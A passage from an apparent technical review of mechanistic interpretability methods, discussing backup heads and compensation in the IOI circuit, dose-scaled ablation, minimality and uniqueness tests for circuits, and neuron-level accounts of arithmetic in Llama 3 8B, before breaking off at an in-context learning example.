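On the IOI task, S was the three name movers, and the test was whether the eight known backups ranked above the other 133 heads. AUC measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133.

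| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Difference between the two effects (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

Subtracting the intact effect matters because heads that were important all along also score high after the removal. The method also depends on choosing the right S. When Gong and colleagues instead used 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

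They then tested whether the top eight heads produce the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze those heads at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond. This caused a further drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. Freezing the eight documented backups caused a drop of 0.57.

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit of primary heads lowered the gap in losses from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, compared with 0.30 for the published circuit. Choosing heads only by their effect after removal lowered it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding backups. A small gap for one choice of K can therefore come from adding influential heads that are not backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with their top eight, the effect on the margin differed by 0.99 logits from the effect of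 removing the name movers and the real backups. Random heads did only slightly worse, at 1.24, so the method is better at ranking backups than at reproducing the effect of removing them.

Outside IOI, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the results were weaker, with an average correlation of only 0.12. For spread computation, choosing S is the harder problem. The IOI task has three obvious main heads, whereas a behavior carried by 500 neurons has no such group. A researcher could remove the top 20 or the top 100 neurons and see which others gain, but the wrong sets in the IOI experiment show how much the answer could depend on that choice.

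### Compensation as a constant opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that compensation does have a single explanation. They argue that compensating components oppose the main ones all the time, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. This differs from the older account, in which a backup switches on when something fails.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two because it compares only two states, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the main signal. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. Suppose a main neuron has activation a on one statement and b on its partner, with midpoint m. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

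dose = 2(m − v) / (b − a)

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, where it doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 is its value on the partner statement.

Every common ablation applies some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation gives a dose of −3. This does more than remove the signal, since it pushes the neuron three times as far past the midpoint as a full reversal would. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs with nearly equal activations can get extreme doses. When Ahmad and colleagues measured mean ablation of the IOI name movers on this scale, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs at head 9.6 and 8% at head 9.9.

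Ahmad and colleagues call the main neurons the core. Llama 3 8B has one and the other three models have two each. Swapping the core's values between the two statements in a pair lowered the model's total effect, the sum of its margins for the right verdict on both, by 52.7% to 56.6%. They describe this drop as the core's share of the effect, but the swap reverses the core's signal instead of removing it. If the core produced the whole verdict, the swap would make the model exchange its two answers, which is a drop of 200%. Setting the core to the midpoint of its two values would probably lower the total effect by closer to 27%.

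Next they measured what 81 later components contributed at each dose. These were neurons and directions inside attention heads, chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. Between +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

Here "own" means what the component contributes when the core is neutral. Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they contributed more as the core's signal weakened, and 16 had positive slopes, meaning their contributions rose and fell with the core's signal. The remaining 13 were flat or too uncertain to classify.

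For one neuron in Qwen 2.5 7B, the own contribution is −1.79 and the slope is −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 with the core at its midpoint. A researcher who ablated the core would see this contribution rise by 1.16 logits and might call the neuron a backup, although it still pushes against the right verdict.

### How the two accounts compare

The evidence for a gradual response is good. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two doses in between. A slightly curved line fitted better, and the response levels off beyond −1, so the law is an approximation for a limited range. These results do not rule out switching, because each point is an average over about 500 prompt pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average would still look gradual.

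Compensation may not always be released opposition. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, including some that support the right verdict in the intact model. One direction in a Mistral attention head contributes about +0.22 normally and +0.30 with the core at its midpoint, as a partly active backup would. In the invented models, the backup and the counterweight have own contributions of 2 and 0 but the same slope of −2, so a negative slope doesn't distinguish them. McGrath and colleagues had already separated these cases with two formulas. In erasure, a later component always writes the negative of an earlier one, while in self-repair it writes nothing until the earlier one changes.

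The IOI results suggest that both exist. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and examined the ten later-layer heads in the published circuit or that they classed with it. Seven had reliable negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that this head stopped opposing the right answer after the knockout. Similar "brake" heads appear in in-context learning.

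But only four of the eight known backups are among the seven. Two others had slopes too close to zero to count (though all ten heads passed under another way of computing the reference values), and two are in the same layer as the name movers, so the intervention couldn't affect them. Gong and colleagues also found that the eight backups together wrote 0.57 logits toward the right name in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. This measures only what the heads write directly to the output, but the change looks like an increase in support for the right name rather than a decrease in opposition to it.

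Conditional co-ablation can help here because it scores the change in an effect's size, ignoring its direction. A backup scores positive because its effect grows from zero, while a counterweight that relaxes toward zero scores negative. The method's success with the IOI backups is therefore evidence that most of them are more than relaxed counterweights. The dose experiment is still a warning for completeness tests, since the size of the compensation depends partly on how far the ablation happens to push the main signal.

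### Looking for a replacement circuit

A direct way to check whether compensation is hiding a second mechanism is to remove the circuit and search the rest of the model for another one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) applies this check to how models choose between a person and a thing as the next word. For example, a person is likely after "The victim was examined by the", and a thing is likely after "The victim was blinded by the". EAP-IG circuits reached 85% faithfulness with 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in three other models, so the behavior is moderately spread out.

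Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges nearly eliminated it. Ablating any other set of 20 high-ranked edges that they tried left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher. They then reran the search, first without those 20 edges and then without the whole circuit.

| Model | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 edges | Best replacement without the top 20 | Best replacement without the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
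| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

Punzo and colleagues found no replacement circuit of any strength. They add that this doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy, because a backup might appear only with a different search objective, with different prompts, or in a much larger set of edges. The last possibility matters most when a behavior is spread across many partial mechanisms.

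The second search also seems to add little to a removal test. The first two columns of results are almost identical, probably because a replacement circuit can rarely do better than all the remaining edges together, whose performance the ablation had already measured.

The choice of edges to remove is also a problem. One of the most important edges was the connection from the input to the first MLP, which helps bring information about the verb into the model. A backup in a later layer would need the same information, so cutting this connection would disable the backup along with the main mechanism. Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups because they removed only the last step, the name movers, and left intact the earlier heads on which the backups also rely. For animacy, the comparable experiment would ablate only the late MLPs that write the preference to the output, then measure which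 other components contribute more.

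## Testing minimality and whether the circuit is the only one

Completeness tests check whether a circuit is missing components, and minimality tests check whether it includes any it doesn't need. Even if a circuit passes both tests, many other circuits may pass them too.

### How the IOI heads passed

The minimality test for a head v removes a set K of other heads from the circuit, then measures how much the logit difference changes when v is also removed. Wang and colleagues used an empty K for only one head, name mover 9.9. For most of the others, K was the rest of the head's class, but some needed a more careful choice. The table shows five of the 26 results.

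| Head | Role | Removed first | Logit difference before and after removing the head | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | duplicate detector | the other two in its class | 1.90 → 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | opposes the right answer | the other opposing head | 3.13 → 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.9 | induction | both opposing heads | 4.07 → 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.6 | name mover | the other two name movers | 1.91 → 2.11 | 6% |
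| 9.0 | backup | the other name movers (apparently including backups) and both opposing heads | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its value in the full model. The two weakest, heads 9.0 and 11.9, each changed it by 0.04 logits, which was 9% of the logit difference the circuit still had at that point.

The test is easy to pass. A change in either direction counts, so head 9.6 passes even though removing it improved the score. The tester can also search for a favorable K, which inflates small effects as greedy search inflates completeness gaps. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.02 logits, someone who tries 20 sets for a component that does nothing will typically measure an effect of about 0.04 logits, enough to pass at a 1% threshold. Measuring the chosen K again on new prompts helps here too.

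### Several hundred equal parts

In the earlier model of 100 equal parts, each part barely met a 1% rule. If 300 components share the behavior equally, each contributes only 0.33%, and no choice of K can raise that because the contributions are additive. All 300 therefore fail the rule, even though removing them together destroys the behavior.

Measuring each component's effect against what remains after removing K would be too lenient. With 250 of the 300 components removed, each remaining component accounts for 2% of what is left, but a nearly irrelevant component would also look important if K were large enough.

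Testing groups makes more sense. A researcher can rank the circuit's members on one set of prompts, remove the lowest-ranked tenth, and measure the loss on other prompts. With 300 equal parts, the loss is still about 10%, whereas removing padding would cause almost no loss. Removing a random tenth wouldn't expose the padding, because each random group would also contain its share of useful components. For similar reasons, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

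### Splitting components more finely

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can become minimal just because someone describes the model in smaller units. In their example, node A performs the task alone, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel.

If the two constant nodes count as one component, zeroing it changes nothing, so the full model isn't minimal. If they count separately, zeroing either one ruins the output, so all three nodes pass the minimality test, even though A alone is just as faithful and complete. The test therefore misses the unnecessary nodes when the components are finer, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

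The example depends on zero ablation, because mean or resample ablation would replace each constant with itself. A pair whose outputs varied between prompts but always canceled would cause the same problem under resample ablation. Such pairs seem more likely when a behavior involves many small contributions in both directions.

With a fixed threshold, splitting a component can also turn a pass into a failure. An MLP that contributes 5% of a behavior passes a 1% threshold, but if that 5% comes equally from 100 of its neurons, each contributes 0.05% and fails. A minimality result for heads is therefore weak evidence about minimality for neurons or edges.

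### What a proof can certify

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. Its toy network has two inputs, a and b, and six nodes. Two nodes copy a, one copies b, two are on when a and b differ, and one is always off. The output is on when an odd number of nodes are on, so it always equals b.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
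|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | the copy of b and both copies of a |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | one copy of a and one "differ" node |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | the copy of b |

The three nodes in Niels and Iván's example are locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the constant pair can be removed together. Even the strictest grade of minimality doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique. If 300 equal parts carry a behavior and the pass mark is 85%, any 255 of them form a smallest possible circuit, and there are about 10^54 ways to choose them.

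Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, which proves statements about every input in a continuous range instead of testing samples. They can certify that a circuit's outputs stay within a set distance of the model's for every small change to chosen images. They can also certify this for every value the removed components could take over such a range, which ordinary ablation tests can't do.

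They tested this on small image classifiers from the verification literature, not on language models. The components were neurons in a digit classifier and convolutional filters in three other networks. Finding a circuit with a guarantee over inputs took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second. The certified circuits had 7 to 30 components on average, only slightly more than the sampled ones. Just 10% to 47% of the sampled circuits met the same standard. Finding circuits with guarantees over replacement values took up to 90 minutes, and those circuits had up to 66 components.

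A greedy search deletes components one at a time as long as the circuit stays faithful. It is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Counterweights violate this condition under ordinary scores, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds when a certificate covers suitable ranges of both inputs and replacement values.

One method for finding how small a circuit could be is to look for "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal makes every remaining circuit fail. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Experiments with this method searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In the 300-part example, the smallest blocking set has 46 members, so that search would find none and put no lower limit on circuit size. The method would therefore work poorly when computation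 is spread across many components, and it is also far too slow for current language models.

### Two IOI circuits with few shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the same task. Their method learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep. It rewards circuits that are accurate and small and whose complement, the edges left out of the circuit, fails at the task. It also penalizes edges that an earlier circuit already uses.

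For IOI it found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Each gets every prompt right when all other edges are zeroed. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, or 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. For eight other sets of prompts, the overlaps were between 5.1% and 11.0%, with accuracies above 91%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms that can each do the task and are all active when it runs normally, but their removal test counts against this. When they remove the first circuit, about 93% of the second remains, but accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. Either the few edges the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

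Their other results indicate that the circuits they found share the edges that matter most to accuracy. Each of 20 searches for IOI circuits was discouraged from reusing edges, but the same 11 edges appeared every time. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost never have an edge in common. With only those 11 edges, the model gets more than 90% of prompts right, and with only three of them it gets 86.7%. Removing those three from the discovered circuits cuts average accuracy to 52.3%.

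The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 suppresses whichever name it attends to, and in the intact model this works against the right answer. With most of its inputs zeroed, the head lacks the information that directs its attention, so it probably attends to the whole sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so suppressing every name lowers "John" more. This would give the right answer by a route that the intact model doesn't rely on.

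The paper argues that even these three edges are dispensable. When the researchers split the prompts by name order and banned the three edges, they still found small, accurate circuits for each group. But within a group, the right name is always in the same position, first or second, so a circuit could score 100% by choosing that position without detecting the repeated name.

The overlap also depends on how closely a circuit must match the model. When Chen and colleagues ran the EdgePruning method on IOI with a loss based only on the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%, compared with 34.0% when the loss covered the full output distribution.

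### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and varies only word frequency. The model sees five random words followed by a target, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

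The 75 circuits looked specialized when judged by their edges. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and appeared in all five models. Yet circuits were on average only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. The paper calls this pattern "phantom specialization". Circuits from repeated runs on one band were also interchangeable, even when only 21% of their edges appeared in all three runs.

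One larger asymmetry appeared in the largest model, where circuits found on common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones, compared with 92% in the other direction. The paper attributes this to the common-word circuits being smaller.

The more lenient test, which keeps whole components instead of single edges, would have hidden much of this. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions reach only about 12% accuracy, but they look nearly complete under the lenient test. Most of the missing edges are shared by at least three of the five conditions. Adding those edges closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap in every model but the smallest.

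A transfer test is convincing only if circuits can fail it, so the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall its partner from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% on their own rule to 57.7% on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

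### Why reruns differ

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate two reasons why a search returns different edges, one of which is the sample of prompts. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and compared the resulting circuits. EAP-IG's circuits were either less stable than those from their own method, CEAP, or about as stable, although both methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

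CEAP uses the same steps between the corrupted and original prompts as EAP-IG. But instead of giving every gradient equal weight, it weights each by how far the component's activation moves in that step:

EAP-IG score = (total movement / number of steps) × sum of gradients

CEAP score = sum of (gradient × movement in that step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. The gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the output rises by 2. EAP-IG gives the component a score of (1/2) × (2 + 0) = 1, while CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, which matches the rise in output. Errors like this matter most when many edges have similar scores, because a small error can then change which edges are included in the circuit.

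The other reason is the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in a similar way for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia 160M. They conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

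The overlaps don't fully support that conclusion, because the word-frequency experiment shows that different edges can perform the same function. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would be better evidence. Wu and colleagues report one circuit that failed this kind of test, promoting plural verbs in one sentence but singular verbs in another.

Circuit overlap also depends on whether circuits are made of whole components or neurons. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components were similar within a task but also overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits of neurons were more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

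### One mechanism or several

Different circuits that score equally well might be samples of one mechanism, each containing enough of it to pass. Or the model might have several mechanisms, which either duplicate each other or handle different prompts. The table gives the expected results in each case, assuming contributions to a single mechanism add up and there are no counterweights.

| Test | Samples of one mechanism | Several mechanisms, each enough | One mechanism per type of prompt |
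|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one circuit from the model | lose that circuit's share | lose little | lose one type of prompt |
| Add the faithfulness of two circuits with no shared parts | at most 100% | up to 200% | at most 100% across all prompts |
| Test a circuit on other types of prompt | works | works | fails |
| Combine two circuits | the margin grows | the margin stays about the same | more types of prompt work |

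The second test has to measure the logit difference. In the earlier example with 100 varying components, any 20 chose the right name on about 99% of prompts, so that model contains five circuits that share no components and are each almost perfectly accurate. But each supplies only 20% of the margin. Chen and colleagues give a similar theoretical explanation that doesn't require separate mechanisms. There are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same output, and a large enough margin keeps the remaining difference from changing the answer.

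Transfer can't distinguish one mechanism from duplicates, since it would succeed in either case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges this and says that only ablating several circuits in the same model would show whether the model has independent pathways. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) likewise pairs faithfulness with a removal score. A full test of two circuits would remove each one separately and then both together. If removing either one alone has little effect but removing both destroys the behavior, the circuits duplicate each other.

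For the copying task, the evidence favors one mechanism across word frequencies, though it may contain redundant routes. For IOI, the near-disjoint circuits don't establish separate mechanisms, because removing one circuit disables the model and the searches repeatedly found the same few edges. The question remains open for the agreement templates. Uniqueness may also vary by prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of pretrained models and found alternative circuits more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

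Low overlap is weak evidence of spread computation. If 20 edges produce nearly all of a behavior and a search pads every circuit with 980 random edges from the rest of GPT-2 small, two such circuits overlap by about 2.5%, even though the behavior is highly concentrated. Conversely, if 300 equal parts carry a behavior, two circuits that each recover 85% of the logit difference must overlap by at least 70%. A more informative test compares how much of the logit difference comes from the shared components with how much comes from the components that change between runs.

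## Example: arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, carried by thousands of neurons

Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =" with "158". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a circuit for such prompts with a faithfulness of 0.96, then traced the answers to about 3,200 neurons. Most of these neurons seem to follow their own simple rule, and they found no single algorithm that connects the rules.

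### From two numbers to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts in which every number is a single token, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They resample-ablated one head or MLP at a time, using a random other prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model moved from 158 toward 38:

effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

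P and P* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The formula measures relative changes, so a rise in the probability of "38" from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts for more than a halving of the probability of "158". Using relative changes in probability seems harmless here, since applying the formula to logits identified the same components.

The first MLP matters at the positions of the two numbers and the operator. A few heads then copy information to the "=" position. Head 16.21 copies the first number, head 2.2 the operator and head 15.13 the second number. From about layer 16, the MLPs at the "=" position turn this information into an answer. A simple classifier can read the answer from the running sum only at that position and from those layers on.

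| Operator | Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 |

The 0.96 is the average for one circuit that combines all 22 of these heads. Every version keeps all the MLPs whole, and the MLPs do most of the computation. So these scores show that arithmetic needs few heads, but not how much of each MLP it needs.

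The researchers ranked the neurons in the later MLPs separately for each operator. Keeping the top 200 in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer and 3,200 neurons in total, was enough for high faithfulness. That total excludes the MLPs in the first half of the model, which were kept whole in this test and contain more than 200,000 neurons. In a separate test, about 1% of the first MLP's neurons were enough.

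Although 1.5% can fairly be called sparse, 3,200 neurons are too many to read one by one. For subject–verb agreement in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to get near-perfect faithfulness and removal completeness. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because they used the logit difference and counted a neuron once for each token position. They also found that circuits were about 100 times larger when they divided an MLP into the numbers in its output vector instead of its neurons.

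### Matching neurons to rules

One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range, so it slightly promotes "158". Other rules that fit this prompt are "the first number is even" and "the result has a 5 in the tens place". Some neurons respond to prompts with two identical numbers, and some division neurons promote a handful of unrelated results.

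An automated procedure labeled the neurons. For a rule that k prompts fit, it took the k prompts on which a neuron was most active and gave the neuron that label if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For rules about the result, it ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the right answer's logit. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

That figure is somewhat generous, because the list contains hundreds of rules, including many overlapping ranges, and a neuron needs to match only one. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tried the same kind of matching with a much shorter list, covering only the digits of the result, and labeled 66 of its 320 addition neurons, or about 20%. The shorter list explains at least part of the gap, so the share of neurons that "follow a rule" depends on which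 rules the researcher allows.

### How the metric can flatter a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues didn't use the logit difference. They put a normalized logit into the usual faithfulness ratio instead:

NL = logit of the right answer / largest logit of any token

The test prompts include only those the model gets right, so the full model's NL is always 1. The next table uses invented logits to compare NL with the logit difference between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

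| | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | NL | Faithfulness by NL | Faithfulness by logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 24.0 | 18.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A | 20.1 | 20.0 | 1 | 100% | 26% |
| Circuit B | 19.7 | 20.0 | 0.985 | 85% | 21% |
| Everything ablated | 18.0 | 20.0 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

Circuit A has lost nearly all of the model's margin but still gets a perfect score, because NL is 1 whenever the right answer has the highest logit. Circuit B gives a wrong answer but would pass an 85% threshold. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes NL, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 20 to every logit in the last row would raise its NL from 0.90 to 0.95.

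The cap at 1 also hides missing counterweights, because their usual sign is a score above 100%. Testing only correct answers leaves out the prompts where the mechanism fails, such as the 16% of the study's multiplications that Llama 3 8B gets wrong.

NL does have one advantage for arithmetic, where there are about 1,000 possible answers. The logit difference between the correct answer and a single chosen wrong answer can be high even when a third number has the highest logit, and NL would detect that. Nikankin and colleagues offer NL as a proxy for accuracy, and Mueller and colleagues list the study among those that measure what helps performance instead of what matches the model. NL is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how much of the model's confidence a circuit accounts for. Confidence is harder to recover than accuracy when thousands of neurons contribute.

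Some evidence suggests that the high score isn't just a product of the metric. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference on two-digit addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. EAP-IG circuits had a CMD of 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random ones. A CMD that low is possible only if around 1% of the edges recover most of the logit difference. But those edges connect whole MLPs, so the result doesn't apply to the 3,200 neurons. It does show that a behavior can look concentrated when measured in edges even if it is spread across many neurons.

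### Removing rules

To test whether the labels are meaningful, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons with a given label and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the label's rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from the prompt. For "226 − 68 =", for example, they looked up every rule that applies and zeroed the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The comparison slightly favors the hypothesis, because the researchers took the best-matching neurons for the applicable rules but drew the controls at random. But they drew the controls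 from the same pool of important neurons, which makes the comparison stricter than one with random neurons from the whole model.

Each answer therefore seems to depend on several rules at once, and the set changes from prompt to prompt. This pattern lies between a behavior split into equal parts and one handled by separate mechanisms for different prompts. The model's mistakes also fit this pattern. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but the combined push of those neurons toward the right answer was slightly weaker.

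Du and colleagues obtained a more drastic result with fewer neurons. Zeroing the 320 neurons with the largest effects on addition cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random ones left it at 92.1%. If 3,200 neurons made equal, additive contributions, losing a tenth of them would shrink the margin by 10% and change few answers. So the contributions must be very unequal, or depend on one another, or zeroing must do damage beyond removing the neurons' signal. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Estimating the size of the mechanism from a removal test alone would be misleading, because the neurons whose removal breaks addition may be far too few to perform it.

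The operators also share more neurons than Nikankin and colleagues suggest. The important neurons for two operators overlap by 54% on average, which they call relatively low. But that percentage is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. For two sets of 3,200, it means about 2,240 in common, or 70% of each set, whereas random choices within each layer would share about 1.5%. Each operator has some neurons of its own, but ablating the important neurons for one would probably damage the others.

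### Addition as rotation

Faithfulness scores a set of neurons without regard to how they work together, so the same high score is compatible with a collection of separate rules or with one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a roughly as

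[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This representation, called a helix, consists of one straight line and four circles, nine values in all. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 7 is at 252. Adding the angles gives 468 degrees, which is the same position as 108 degrees. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. The other circles give information such as whether the sum is even.

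In GPT-J, a few heads bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the model's actual vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix.

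They couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one, but they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms. This matters for the comparison because Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B.

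The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even results follows a rule in one account and reads the circle with T = 2 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features play a part but think they give only a partial view. The accounts differ mainly on whether the model first builds one representation of the sum, which later neurons read, or many neurons detect properties of the answer separately. Du and colleagues found a hint of shared structure when they steered the last digit of Llama 3 8B's answers. Adjusting 50 neurons for the old digit and 50 for the new one worked 81% of the time but was often less successful when the digits were four or five apart, which they suggest might reflect the helix.

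*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic representations throughout language models, but also finds that models that share them can differ in how usable the information is.

Even if the trigonometric account is right, the computation is still spread out. Kantamneni and Tegmark had to keep 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, for the model to get 80% of prompts right with the rest mean-ablated. They chose accuracy for this test because ablating some neurons had raised their version of the logit difference while lowering accuracy. They suggest this happened because the ablation helped some prompts much more than others. Another possible reason is that their version tracks only the change in the right answer's logit, so unlike the usual logit difference, it also rises when every answer's logit rises.

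### Words and code

A follow-up from July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tests whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a sum appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The researchers ranked neurons separately for each format. The overlap between the rankings peaked at the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the most important neurons are the most widely shared. Removing the shared neurons did severe damage, while removing random sets of the same size did little.

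The paper also examines problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. The paper concludes that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. That may be right, but these neurons write the answer to the output, so copying their activations partly copies the answer. This would probably correct the failures even if they began in an earlier, format-specific step.

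The rule labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though addition had the highest share at 53.9%. Many kept some labels and gained or lost others, and the average overlap in labels between two formats was 0.75. Either the neurons do somewhat different work in each format or the 60% cutoff turns small changes in activity into different labels.

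*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuit edges in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but merely spelling out the expression used a different circuit. Circuits for grammar were largely separate from those for arithmetic. This is good evidence that the circuit depends more on the task than on the vocabulary. But an edge between two MLPs can carry the output of thousands of neurons, so two tasks could share every edge and still rely on different neurons.

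## Example: in-context learning, carried by populations of attention heads

Learning a labeling rule from examples in the prompt depends on many attention heads, whereas arithmetic in Llama 3 8B needs few heads but thousands of neurons. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Andrew Gao and William Gao, November 2026) traces this behavior mainly in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. The paper explains most of the mechanism, which makes it easier to see where the scores are right and wrong.

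### Looking up a label

Each prompt lists up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar". Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Some prompts use symbol labels like "foo" and "bar", and others use rare words such as "quil" and "zorp".

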